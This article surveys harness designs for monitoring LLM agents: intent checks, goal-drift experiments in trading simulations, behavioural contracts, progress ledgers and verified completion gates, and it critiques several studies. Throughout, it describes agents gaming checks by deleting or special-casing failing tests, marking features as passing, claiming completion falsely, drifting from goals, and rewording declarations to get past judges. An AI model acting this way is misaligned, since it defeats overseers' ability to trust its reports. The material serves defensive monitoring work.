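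Kang and colleagues report no false alarms on tasks without an attack. For the 97 AgentDojo tasks, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3% per task, at 95% confidence. Before using the check to block automatically, a developer should run it on a much larger sample of ordinary work.

### Responses to a divergence

The response should depend on how certain the finding is and whether the harness can undo the action. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, an Internet-Draft from Huawei, list several possibilities: refusing the action, continuing with reduced capabilities, asking for confirmation, renegotiating the request and switching to a fallback. For the date-parsing agent, a developer might choose these:

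| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The command would delete a test | Refuse it and name the limit |
| The declared objective omits a limit | Hold the call, send the specification and request a new declaration |
| A judge doubts that an edit serves the objective | Save a copy, permit the edit and flag it for review |
| A judge doubts that publishing the repair serves the objective | Pause and ask the developer |
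| The agent wants to publish but has not run the tests since its last edit | Run the tests first |

The last row is an example of what Jiang and colleagues call a silent failure, in which a required control is missing from the record. A harness that checks only for forbidden actions won't detect this, since every action in the log may be permissible. It needs a list of the controls that should appear in the record.

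A refusal should help the agent continue with legitimate work. Under the IDP, it includes the fields to change, the reason, a copy of the declaration, the number of earlier refusals and preferably a list of currently available actions. Sato warns against revealing the thresholds in the organisation's rules because an agent could exploit them, yet the draft's own example includes the minimum confidence the agent needs, 0.75. An agent could satisfy that rule by writing a higher number. For the date parser, the harness can safely name the limit the agent broke, but it should not reveal what wording the judge would accept.

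Repeated attempts also weaken the check. If a judge catches a divergent declaration 90% of the time, and the agent rewords it twice after refusals, the chance that at least one of the three versions passes is 1 − 0.9³ = 27%, assuming independent verdicts. Cong and colleagues found a small effect in this direction, with the share of successful attacks growing from 4.0% to 6.5% when they raised the limit on plan rewrites from one to four. The harness should therefore count refusals itself and call a person when the count reaches a limit, as Sato also requires.

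The harness should determine when to call that person, because an agent that triggers its own approval requests can bypass them, as Jiang and colleagues note. At step 40, the developer should see the specification, the declared objective and the exact tool call side by side, in addition to the agent's account of the problem. A prompt such as "One test still fails; approve the next step?" would hide the reason for the pause.

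### Changing the specification during a run

Some divergences are reasonable responses to new information. The date-parsing agent may discover that the fault lies in a calendar module the parser calls, and so abandon its first plan and edit that module. This changes the plan but not the specification. The harness should let the agent revise its plan freely, and should compare each new plan with the same specification.

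Other discoveries do affect the specification. Suppose the failing test expects the parser to accept 30 February. A correct parser would fail that test, so the right solution is to change the expected result. The original task neither permits nor forbids this, so the agent should explain the problem and propose an amendment. The developer, or someone else with authority over the task, then decides.

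If the developer agrees, the harness stores a new version and keeps the old one:

```json
{
  "specification": "date-parser-repair",
  "version": 2,
  "replaces": 1,
  "approved_by": "developer",
  "applies_from_step": 26,
  "change": "The expected result for 30 February may be corrected",
  "reason": "The date does not exist"
}
```

The agent may draft the text of the change, but only the harness should write the record, after checking the approver's identity. Each later declaration should cite the version it follows. An investigator can then see that an edit to the test at step 27 was legitimate, whereas the same edit at step 20 would have needed approval. The ban on deleting tests still applies, because the amendment does not mention it.

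An amendment can also arrive after a check has approved an action but before the action runs. Haryanto's Intents can be revoked or replaced at any time, so the design requires each check to use a consistent snapshot of the Intent and the evidence. In the date-parsing example, the harness should repeat the check if the developer adds a limit while a tool call is waiting. It also has to send the new version to the model. Otherwise the agent may keep declaring the old objective, and the harness will report a divergence that the amendment caused.

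Sato's stricter rule avoids these timing problems by requiring a new session for any change to the endorsed outcome. It suits a short booking task better than a long repair, where a new session might lose much of what the agent has learned.

Text the agent finds during its work must not count as an amendment, even if it looks like an instruction. Some users do want an agent to follow instructions in a document, for example to complete every task listed in an email. Kang and colleagues argue that the only secure way to allow this is for the user to mark that document as trusted. The harness can record the user's decision like any other amendment.

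The harness's corrections can also change the task. In a case that Cong and colleagues present as a success, a user asks an agent to free disk space by deleting all logs in a system folder. The tool gate blocks the deletion, and the agent writes a new plan that cleans the user's cache folder instead. This plan passes every check. Blocking the deletion may have been right, but the new plan deletes different files from the ones the user named. The harness should have required the user's approval before allowing the substitution.

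Delegation creates a similar risk. If the date-parsing agent hands part of its work to a second agent with the instruction "make the test suite pass", the second agent's declarations can match that instruction, which omits both of the developer's limits. Jiang and colleagues recommend binding the original request to its constraints at the start, carrying both through every transfer and checking them again where the action takes place. The harness should therefore compare the second agent's declarations and tool calls with the developer's full specification as well as with the first agent's instruction.

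## Measuring drift over a whole run

Goal drift is a gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from its assigned goal. A run can end far from its goal even when every step looks acceptable on its own and passes its checks.

In the date-parsing task, the agent's declared objective can drift a few words at a time if the harness compares each declaration only with the previous one. "Correct the date parser without deleting tests" becomes "get the date test to pass" and then "make the test suite pass", and each version resembles the one before. Comparing every declaration with the stored specification prevents this.

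That comparison doesn't help when the scope of the work grows. The parser calls a calendar module, which calls a time-zone module, and the agent edits all three. Each edit serves the declared objective and stays within both limits, but by step 40 the agent has rewritten much of the library to repair one test. The harness can detect this only if it adds up the changes.

An agent may also drift by failing to do something. Suppose it disables a slow test at step 15 to work faster and never re-enables it. The agent has not broken the ban on deleting tests, because the test still exists, and the omission does not occur at any particular later step.

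### Experiments in a simulated stock market

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) measured drift by what agents bought and sold. Each agent managed a portfolio for a fictional firm, and its system prompt instructed it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers sorted the stocks into two groups so that money spent on one goal could not be spent on the other. Each step represented one quarter of trading.

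In some runs, the agent received messages that favoured the other goal. News articles described more successful competitors, and stakeholders complained by email about the fund's direction. Once the agent had started to drift, further articles praised the change. None of the messages directly instructed it to change its goal.

In other runs, the system prompt told the agent to temporarily pursue the opposite goal, such as making profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to its main goal. This phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps. The agent had to notice for itself when the phase was over.

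Arike and colleagues calculated two scores, both relative to a baseline run without pressure or a temporary goal:

drift through actions = *φ*(baseline) − *φ*(run)

drift through inaction = *ψ*(run) − *ψ*(baseline)

Here *φ* is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in stocks that fit its main goal, and *ψ* is the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that fit the temporary goal. Negative results count as 0. If the baseline agent invests 80% of its budget in stocks that fit the main goal and the agent under pressure invests 60%, drift through actions is 0.2.

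The four models tested are now several generations old. With a plain statement of the goal and 30 steps of pressure, drift through actions ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. A prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly for every model.

That stronger prompt was not enough to prevent drift when agents had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, but after the longest phase, under pressure, it scored 0.72 for drift through inaction because it had not sold the old ones. Drift through inaction exceeded drift through actions across models and conditions, so a monitor that examines only an agent's actions would miss the larger part of the drift.

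To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length. This produced much less drift, so distance from the system prompt was not the main problem. When they kept the portfolio but emptied the agent's context after the temporary phase, drift no longer increased with the length of that phase. They concluded that agents tend to continue patterns of behaviour in their context, though most of the correlations in their direct test of this were not statistically significant. This suggests that a harness could reduce drift by restarting the agent with the stored specification between phases of a task, though the agent would lose some of what it has learned.

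### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored the portfolio at each step instead of adding up all purchases, so an agent that corrected its course could return to a score of 0. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted in 30 steps of pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did drift.

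The newer models were less reliable when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually appeared to identify the correct goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

In the hardest test, the newer models took control ten steps after a 32-step temporary phase ended, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten more steps. The others typically invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, the same failure to act that Arike and colleagues found. Most models recovered much better in a second simulation, where agents decided the order of patients in an emergency department. Menon and colleagues suggest that the simpler choices there may explain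 the difference.

Some harnesses let a cheap model start a task and a stronger one finish it. These results suggest that if the first model drifts from the goal, the stronger model can drift too when it continues the conversation. However, both simulations offered a choice between two clearly opposed goals, whereas "make the test suite pass" overlaps heavily with the task the developer assigned.

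### Agent Behavioral Contracts

A trading simulation has a known right answer at every step. For ordinary work, Bhardwaj proposes a contract for the whole session and a score that measures how far the agent has departed from it. The contract is a tuple,

*C* = (*P*, *I*, *G*, *R*),

of preconditions, invariants, governance policies and recovery mechanisms. Invariants apply to the state of the work and governance policies to the agent's actions. Both come in a hard form, where a single violation breaches the contract, and a soft form, where a violation is tolerable if the agent recovers soon enough. A contract for the date-parsing agent could contain:

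| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The date test exists and fails at the start |
| Hard invariant | The public interface is the same as at the start |
| Soft invariant | All tests that passed at the start still pass |
| Hard governance policy | No tool call deletes a test |
| Soft governance policy | No step uses more than 5,000 tokens |
| Recovery mechanism | If an edit breaks a working test, ask the agent to repair or undo it |

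The distinction is useful because a repair often breaks a soft invariant for a step or two, and a harness that stopped the run each time would prevent legitimate work.

Because language models are unpredictable, Bhardwaj defines compliance as a probability. Let *H*(*t*) be the share of hard rules that hold at step *t*, and *S*(*t*) the share of soft rules. An agent (*p*, *δ*, *k*)-satisfies the contract if, given that the preconditions hold,

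Pr[*H*(*t*) = 1 at every step] ≥ *p*, and

Pr[every time *S*(*t*) < 1 − *δ*, it returns to at least 1 − *δ* within *k* steps] ≥ *p*.

The recovery must also happen before the session ends. With *p* = 0.95, *δ* = 0.1 and *k* = 3, at least 95% of runs have no hard violation. In at least 95% of runs, whenever fewer than 90% of the soft rules hold, the agent gets back to 90% within three steps. These may not be the same runs, so as few as 90% of all runs could meet both conditions.

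The soft condition limits how long each lapse can last, but not the total time out of compliance. With *k* = 3, an agent could fall below the threshold for three steps, recover for one, and repeat this throughout the run, satisfying the condition while being out of compliance three-quarters of the time. A developer who cares about the total should limit that as well.

Bhardwaj uses recovery to argue that long sessions can be reliable. With independent steps, 99% compliance gives only a 37% chance of a clean 100-step run. If the harness repairs 95% of violations in time, the probability that none remains unrepaired is at least

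1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95.

The second figure counts a repaired violation as a success, which is reasonable for a broken test but not for a leaked email.

### The drift score

The drift score combines the share of broken rules with a change in the mix of actions:

*D*(*t*) = *w*₁ × (1 − *C*(*t*)) + *w*₂ × JSD(*A*, *B*)

*C*(*t*) is the weighted share of all rules that hold. *A* is the distribution of the agent's recent actions, such as how often it reads, edits and tests, and *B* is a reference distribution from a session that followed the rules. The two weights add up to 1. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives defaults of 0.6 for the rules and 0.4 for the actions.

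JSD stands for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To calculate it, the harness averages the two distributions to get *M*, takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from *M*, and averages the two results:

JSD(*A*, *B*) = ½ KL(*A*, *M*) + ½ KL(*B*, *M*).

With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no action in common. Bhardwaj expects this part to give early warning, because an agent's mix of actions may change before it breaks a rule.

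### The bound *α*/*γ*

Bhardwaj models the score as the result of a constant push away from the contract, a pull back towards it and random noise:

d*D* = (*α* − *γD*) d*t* + *σ* d*W*.

Here *α* is the natural rate of drift, *γ* the strength of recovery and *σ* the size of the noise d*W*. The equation describes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a quantity that fluctuates around a fixed level. The long-run average score is *α*/*γ*.

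With *α* = 0.05 and *γ* = 0.25 per step, the long-run average is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. At that level, the pull is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which cancels the push. Starting from 0, the expected score reaches about 0.13 after four steps and 0.19 after 12. Doubling *γ* would halve the long-run average to 0.1.

This limits only the average score. In the model, the score is above 0.2 half of the time. If *σ* is 0.05, the score has a standard deviation of 0.07 and exceeds 0.3 about 8% of the time. Bhardwaj also states the condition *γ* > *α*, but this only ensures that the average is below 1, which is already the highest possible score.

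The result follows from the equation, so its usefulness depends on whether agents behave as the equation describes. It assumes that *α*, *γ* and *σ* stay constant, that recovery strengthens in proportion to drift, and that the run is long compared with 1/*γ*, which is four steps in the example. The theorem also defines *D* as the divergence of actions alone, whereas the drift score includes broken rules.

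The constant push is the most doubtful assumption. If agents imitate what they find in their context, as Arike and colleagues suggest, drift will cause more drift. Suppose each unit of drift adds 0.15 to the push in the example. The long-run average then rises from 0.2 to 0.05/(0.25 − 0.15) = 0.5. If each unit added 0.25 or more, there would be no stable average.

Recovery also depends on detection. If the agent writes code that merely recognises the date test, it may break no rule and keep its usual mix of actions, so its measured drift is 0 and nothing corrects it.

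### What the 1,980 sessions show

Bhardwaj tested the framework in 1,980 sessions with seven models from six vendors. Of these, 420 compared agents with and without a contract, 240 used longer conversations, 720 introduced adversarial prompts and 600 removed parts of the contract. Only the first experiment included all seven models. Every session was a conversation about financial advice, and GPT-4o mini judged the replies against 12 rules.

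In the main result, agents with contracts detect 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts miss. An agent without a contract has no detector, so it misses every violation, however well or badly it behaves. The result therefore doesn't show that contracts improve behaviour.

Bhardwaj ran the same evaluator over the recorded sessions without contracts. The table shows four of the seven models, and each pair lists the result under a contract first.

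| Model | Soft violations per session | Soft rules satisfied | Hard rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.07 / 0.00 | 83.1% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.50 / 0.30 | 81.9% / 97.0% | 94.6% / 91.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.23 / 0.00 | 85.5% / 98.7% | 100% / 99.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.83 / 0.20 | 81.0% / 98.7% | 88.2% / 83.8% |

At face value, the agents with contracts followed the soft rules less well than the agents without them. Bhardwaj argues instead that contracts reveal violations that were already there, as a new test suite reveals old bugs. But then the evaluator should have found similar numbers of violations in the recordings, and it found almost none. The method of measurement may also differ between the conditions. Without a contract, Llama has no soft violations yet satisfies only 98.7% of the soft rules, and those two figures cannot come from the same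 count.

The improvement in compliance with hard rules is better evidence of a benefit, although it was significant only for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3. However, only the agents with contracts had the rules in their prompts, and the harness logged hard violations without trying to correct them, so the prompts probably account for most of the improvement.

The mix of actions seems to have contributed nothing to the reported drift scores. GPT-5.2 committed 6.07 soft violations and no hard ones in six turns with 12 rules each. Dividing 6.07 by 72 (six turns times 12 rules) gives 0.084, its reported drift score. The same calculation reproduces the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 (0.117) and Mistral Large 3 (0.154). The experiments therefore do not test whether the mix of actions gives early warning.

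The results do not confirm the bound either. Under the equation, the expected score changes fastest at first and then levels off, but in 12-turn sessions GPT-5.2's score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169. The abstract reports a bound below 0.27, but this corresponds to the highest score observed, 0.264. There was also no comparison group, because Bhardwaj left drift undefined for agents without contracts.

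For each of the four models tested, average drift was the same to three decimal places with the full contract, without the recovery mechanism, and with no rules at all. Removing recovery should have raised the score, because recovery pulls drift down. Bhardwaj attributes the identical averages to the score depending only on actions, but that contradicts the score's definition. Independent sessions under different contracts would also be very unlikely to agree so closely.

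The original paper was a single-author preprint with a pending patent, and it withheld implementation details. Bhardwaj and two co-authors have since withdrawn the patent claim and published the missing formulas. They also tested the original paper's assumption that agents in a chain fail independently. In 18,000 runs with two agents, two copies of the same model failed together in 90% of the cases where either failed. A harness that uses one model as both agent and judge may therefore get much less protection than the separate error rates of the agent and judge suggest.

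*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) and *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cite the framework's limits on drift as existing work, and neither lists a new test of the drift bound among its contributions. No independent replication of the drift results appears to exist.

### What counts of actions miss

Even a better experiment would have to address a weakness in the score. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the mix of a date-parsing agent's last 20 actions and a reference mix of 50% reading, 30% editing and 20% testing.

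| What the agent does | Read | Edit | Test | Delete | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as in the reference session | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves from exploring the code to testing its repair | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0.096 |
| Deletes the failing test | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.027 |
| Writes code that recognises the test | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the share of reading falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the share of testing rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The average distribution is 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, so the divergence is

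0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35) ≈ 0.096.

The agent has only moved to the next phase of its work, but this shift scores more than three times as high as deleting the test. With the default weights, the shift adds 0.038 to the drift score, nearly as much as breaking one of 12 equally weighted rules (0.05). An alarm sensitive enough to detect the deletion would go off in almost every normal run. The counts also don't record order, so testing after an edit looks the same as testing before it.

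The other half of the score would catch the deletion, because it breaks a rule. For omissions, a harness can keep a list of what the agent still has to do. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor that does this. If a contract requires a confirmation after each refund, the obligation stays open until the agent sends one. At the end of the session, the monitor reminds the agent of any open obligations, and the contract fails if the agent doesn't act. In the date-parsing task, switching off a test could create an obligation to switch it on again. Somebody has to write that rule in advance, but the monitor needs no reference session.

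### What a series of declared objectives could add

Declarations could explain why the mix of actions changed. If the agent declares that it is now confirming its repair, the harness can compare the agent's actions with a reference for testing instead of one for the whole task. The shift in the second row of the table would then score close to 0. An agent could declare the wrong phase to avoid an alarm, so the declaration should affect only the choice of reference.

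A series of declarations also shows when an objective changed and whether it changed back. If one declaration omits a limit and the next restores it, the agent may have just abbreviated. If the limit is missing from step 28 onwards, the harness can start its review of the work at that step. It can also add up the files that the agent edited under each objective, which would reveal the growth from one module to three.

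Arike and colleagues came closest to measuring what this would achieve. At the end of each run with a temporary goal, they asked the agent to state the goal it was generally following. A language model then classified the answer as the assigned goal, the competing goal or a mixture. Models that drifted more in their trading also stated a wrong or mixed goal more often, and GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs.

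The match was imperfect for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which never stated a wrong goal, even in the condition where it scored 0.72 for inaction. A harness that relied on the model's statements would have missed the old stocks still in the portfolio. Menon and colleagues also found newer models that identified the correct goal but failed to pursue it. Declarations may therefore be better for detecting agents that have adopted another goal than agents that are neglecting the right one.

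Arike and colleagues asked the agent to state its goal only once, after the last step, so their results cannot show whether a changed declaration comes before changed behaviour. Nobody appears to have measured this with declarations at every step. A suitable experiment would count the steps from a change in the stated goal to the first wrong purchase, and record how often the stated goal changed when the purchases stayed right. It would also need runs without declarations, because restating a goal can change what an agent does.

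## Progress reports and claims of completion

A drift score measures how far an agent has departed from its contract, but not how much of the task is left. A harness needs a progress report for that, and the date-parsing agent could give one in four ways.

| Statement | Example | What the harness can check |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "80% complete" | Nothing, unless the total consists of items it can count |
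| Next step | "Rerun the date test" | Whether the next action matches, but not whether it helps |
| Checklist | "Fault found; parser edited; test not yet passing" | Each item that has a test or leaves a trace in the log |
| Completion claim | "The date parser is repaired" | The completion conditions in the specification |

A percentage means little in a repair, because the date test either passes or fails. In a project with 200 required features, of which 160 pass their tests, the harness can calculate the 80% without the agent's estimate. That figure counts all features equally, though the last 40 may take longer than the first 160.

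The harness can check an agent's declared next step against the action the agent then takes. If the agent declares "rerun the date test" three times in a row but edits the parser each time, ordinary code can detect the mismatch. The harness can also detect some stalls without any declaration, for example when the same command keeps returning the same error.

A false completion claim does the most damage, because in a basic loop it ends the run. An agent may make one by mistake if it overlooks a requirement or relies on an old test result.

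### Magentic-One's progress ledger

Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, described an early system in which progress reports control the run. One agent, the Orchestrator, directs four others that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The Orchestrator keeps a task ledger with known facts, facts to find out, educated guesses and a plan. It also keeps a progress ledger, for which it answers five questions in every round:

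- Has the team fully satisfied the request?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent receive?

If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the Orchestrator adds 1 to a stall counter. In the experiments, the Orchestrator carried on while the counter was at 2 or below, which gave the team a chance to recover from small errors. Once the counter went above 2, the Orchestrator considered what had gone wrong and what it had learned, updated the task ledger and wrote a new plan. All the agents then cleared their contexts and started on the new plan. The run ended when the Orchestrator judged the task complete or reached a limit on time or attempts.

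When Fourney and colleagues tested a simpler Orchestrator on questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, performance fell by 31%. The simpler version lacked ledgers, planning and explicit instructions to the other agents, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of tracking progress. The model was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

A language model answers all five questions, so the stall counter is only as reliable as that model's judgment. An Orchestrator running the date-parsing task might count deleting the failing test as progress, because one fewer test would fail.

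Later systems gave some decisions to the user or to ordinary code. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the ledger also records whether the current step is complete and whether the team needs a new plan, which the user has to approve. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) uses similar ledgers for tax decisions, but only ordinary code manages them. The code records completed subtasks, validation results, retries and unresolved failures, and it starts each subtask when the ones it depends on are complete. This works because the researchers knew all the subtasks and their order in advance. Developers rarely know this when an agent has to find a bug.

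### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, deals with software projects that take many sessions, each of which starts with an empty context. Given only a short request, such as to build a clone of claude.ai, Claude Opus 4.5 typically failed in one of two ways. It tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, or, in a later session, it saw the existing features and declared the job done.

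To prevent both, the harness begins with a session that expands the request into a list of features, more than 200 for the claude.ai clone, and marks all of them as failing. Each entry has a category, a description, steps for testing the feature and a field called `passes`. For the date parser, an entry in this format might be:

```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "Accepts 29 February in leap years only",
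  "steps": [
    "Parse 29 February 2024 and expect a date",
    "Parse 29 February 2023 and expect an error"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

In each later session, an agent reads the list, makes some progress and leaves notes for the next session. A feature now counts as unfinished until an agent records it as finished, so an agent that finds 120 entries marked `false` has good reason not to declare the project complete.

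However, the agent itself changes the entries to `true`. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, Anthropic found JSON more robust than Markdown for this list, and the prompt tells agents not to remove or edit tests. These measures make tampering less likely but don't prevent it. A summary with the same title as the post, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, adds that agents often tested parts of the code and marked a feature as complete even though it failed in the user interface. A stricter harness would reject all the agent's edits to the list, run the test steps itself and then set `passes`.

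The list can also be incomplete, because a model writes it and any requirement the model overlooks never shows up as unfinished. The format also suits features better than limits, since a harness that recorded `true` for "no tests deleted" early in the run would miss a later deletion.

### Evaluators and goal loops

In March 2026, a follow-up post by Anthropic reported that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is obviously mediocre. The system it described therefore used one agent to build an application and another to evaluate it. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on a contract that defined "done" and how to test it. One contract had 27 criteria. The evaluator then used the running application in a browser, and the stage failed if any criterion fell below its threshold.

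The evaluator needed a lot of correction as well. In early runs, it found faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer read its logs and revised its prompt several times before its verdicts became reasonable. In one comparison, a single agent and the full harness each built a program for making video games. Games made with the single agent's program did not respond to the player's input. The harness's version worked, but cost more than 20 times as much. The harness's own developer judged the comparison, which covered only one request, so it gives little idea of how large the benefit usually is.

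Premature claims of completion also depend on the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early as it approached its context limit, while Opus 4.5 did not in the same harness. With Opus 4.6, the engineer reduced the evaluation to one pass at the end and found evaluation worthwhile only for tasks that the model could not do reliably alone.

Some software libraries offer a simpler version of this arrangement, a goal loop, in which the agent keeps working until a judge approves the result. With Strands Agents' *GoalLoop*, the developer states the goal in ordinary language, and a judge grades each response and returns feedback if it falls short. By default, the judge uses the same model as the agent, so it may miss the same errors.

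Mastra's *Goals* describes a loop that stores the objective with the conversation, so it survives a restart. A judge model gives a score of 1 if the agent has achieved the objective, 0.5 if the agent is waiting for the user, and 0 otherwise. By default, the loop pauses after 50 evaluations. Developers can give the judge read-only tools to inspect the work instead of relying on the agent's account. But Mastra skips the evaluation if no judge model is configured, even when the developer has written a separate scoring function, so a configuration error can turn off the check without stopping the agent.

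Because a goal loop ends at the first approval, a judge's errors accumulate in one direction. Suppose an agent cannot complete a task, and the judge wrongly approves an unfinished result 5% of the time. If its verdicts are independent, the probability of a false approval within *n* evaluations is

1 − 0.95*ⁿ*,

which is 23% for 5 evaluations and 92% for 50. Verdicts on similar results are unlikely to be independent, but a developer should still set a low limit. Strands sets none by default, although it displays a warning.

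Both libraries let developers replace the judge with code. In one example from the Strands documentation, the code runs the project's tests and approves the work if they all pass. In the date-parsing task, the code would also have to check that the original test still exists.

### Verify-gated completion

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) treats a completion claim as a request that a separate verifier grants or refuses. The verifier can read the work but not change it, so it cannot repair a result and then approve its own repair. The system refuses the claim if the evidence is weak or out of date, if someone skipped the check, or if nobody is responsible for the task. Mastra's loop, by contrast, accepts a completion claim when the judge is missing.

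The recorded data provide little evidence of how well this works. Of 1,800 verifications, 1,791 (99.5%) were recorded as successes, but Nguyen and Tran stress that this is not the share of tasks completed correctly. Either excellent agents or a lenient verifier could produce such a figure. Most of the data are synthetic, only 17 events came from production, and the study did not include a comparison with a system that lacked the gate.

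An experimental checker that could not block anything was also tested. It was right about only 2 of the 518 cases it would have blocked, so it remained advisory. This kind of result is expected from the earlier arithmetic on false alarms when nearly all claims are sound.

### SpecHarness

A gate at the end of a run may catch errors too late to correct them easily. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SpecHarness, which checks individual requirements throughout the run. (A different group developed VIGIL.) The agent can plan, act and request completion, but only evidence from an authorised validator can change the record of what the agent has achieved.

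The system works as follows:

1. A language model reads the material that the agent can see, which includes the task, any guidelines, the instructions for relevant skills and the workspace. It extracts individual requirements, called directions, and links each to its source.
2. The harness turns these into obligations. An obligation can block completion only if the source makes it mandatory, its details come from the source and a qualified validator can test it. Vague or subjective requirements remain advice to the agent, or the harness leaves them out of enforcement.
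3. The agent proposes an action, a repair or the end of the run.
4. After an action, the validator examines the resulting files or other state. It ignores the agent's description and any success message from the tool.
5. The harness records `passed` or `failed` in a ledger that the agent cannot edit, together with the versions of everything the result depended on. If the validator crashes, the recorded state does not change.
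6. If any of those versions changes, the result becomes stale. The harness can no longer use it to justify completion and has to run the validator again.

An obligation *o* therefore counts as satisfied when three conditions hold:

Sat(*o*) ⇔ recorded(*o*) ∧ meets(*o*) ∧ fresh(*o*).

For Sat(*o*) to hold, the ledger must contain a result for obligation *o*, that result must meet the obligation's condition, and nothing the result depended on may have changed since. The harness lets the run end successfully only if Sat(*o*) holds for every mandatory obligation that applies at that point.

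A validator qualifies only if it always gives the same result for the same files and other inputs. Li and colleagues tested each candidate on correct work, deliberate violations, missing inputs and crashes. Of the 278 candidates for SkillsBench, their main benchmark, 250 qualified.

For 110 of the 250 corresponding obligations, SpecHarness can also block a forbidden action before it runs. To promise this, the researchers had to find every other route to the same effect. Their 1,628 tests revealed 11 bypasses, including four through programs started by other programs, and they excluded the affected routes from the promise. The other 140 obligations are checked after the action, for example by comparing test files before and after each step.

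### The date test as an obligation

In the date-parsing task, "so that the failing test passes" would become an obligation linked to that phrase in the specification. Its validator could compare the test file with a copy stored outside the agent's folder and then run the test. The result depends on the test, the parser and the calendar module the parser calls, so the harness records the versions of all three.

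Suppose the harness refuses the deletion at step 41 and the agent goes back to repairing the parser.

| Step | What happens | Ledger entry for the date test |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | The validator runs the test after an edit | Failed |
| 41 | The agent tries to delete the test, and the harness refuses | Failed |
| 44 | The agent corrects the calculation of leap years | Passed |
| 45 | The agent tidies up the calendar module | Stale; failed after the harness reruns the test |
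| 46 | The agent claims that the repair is complete, and the harness refuses | Failed |
| 47 | The agent undoes the change to the calendar module | Stale; passed after another rerun |
| 48 | The agent claims completion again | Passed and still fresh |

At step 46, the agent may believe that the test passes, because it did two steps earlier. A checklist with a `true` entry from step 44 would support that belief, but the versions in the ledger show that the entry describes an older state of the code.

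Even at step 48, the harness also needs fresh evidence for the two limits before it ends the run.

If validation failed at step 41 because the agent had deleted the file, the ledger would record `failed`, since the validator requires the test to exist. But the validator would accept code that merely recognises this one test, because it would not enforce the instruction to "repair the cause of the failure". A developer could make this shortcut much less useful by supplying further dates that the agent has not seen.

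### Results on SkillsBench

SkillsBench contains 87 tasks in which agents use tools to produce files or other results. Official tests, hidden from the agent and SpecHarness, determine whether a task passes. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted 509 directions from the visible material, and Li and colleagues checked whether seven models followed them. Without SpecHarness, the models followed 79.6% to 86.4% of the directions, and the share of tasks they claimed to have completed exceeded the share they passed by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points.

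The table compares each agent alone with the same agent under SpecHarness. A false acceptance is a run that the system accepted as complete even though it failed the official tests.

| Model | Passed, alone → SpecHarness | False acceptances, alone → SpecHarness | Alone, neither passed nor accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.3% → 85.1% | 28.7% → 6.9% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.0% → 81.6% | 31.0% → 10.3% | 0% |
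| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% → 79.3% | 37.9% → 12.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.9% → 67.8% | 32.2% → 14.9% | 6.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.5% → 69.0% | 29.9% → 11.5% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 54.0% → 65.5% | 36.8% → 17.2% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.9% → 63.2% | 33.3% → 16.1% | 13.8% |
| Mean | 61.1% → 73.1% | 32.8% → 12.8% | 6.1% |

The pass rate rose significantly for all seven models, and the average share of unmet directions fell from 17.4% to 9.3%. On GuideBench, a set of 1,042 decisions governed by written guidelines, the mean pass rate also rose, from 86.2% to 91.3%, and false acceptances fell from 13.8% to 6.9%.

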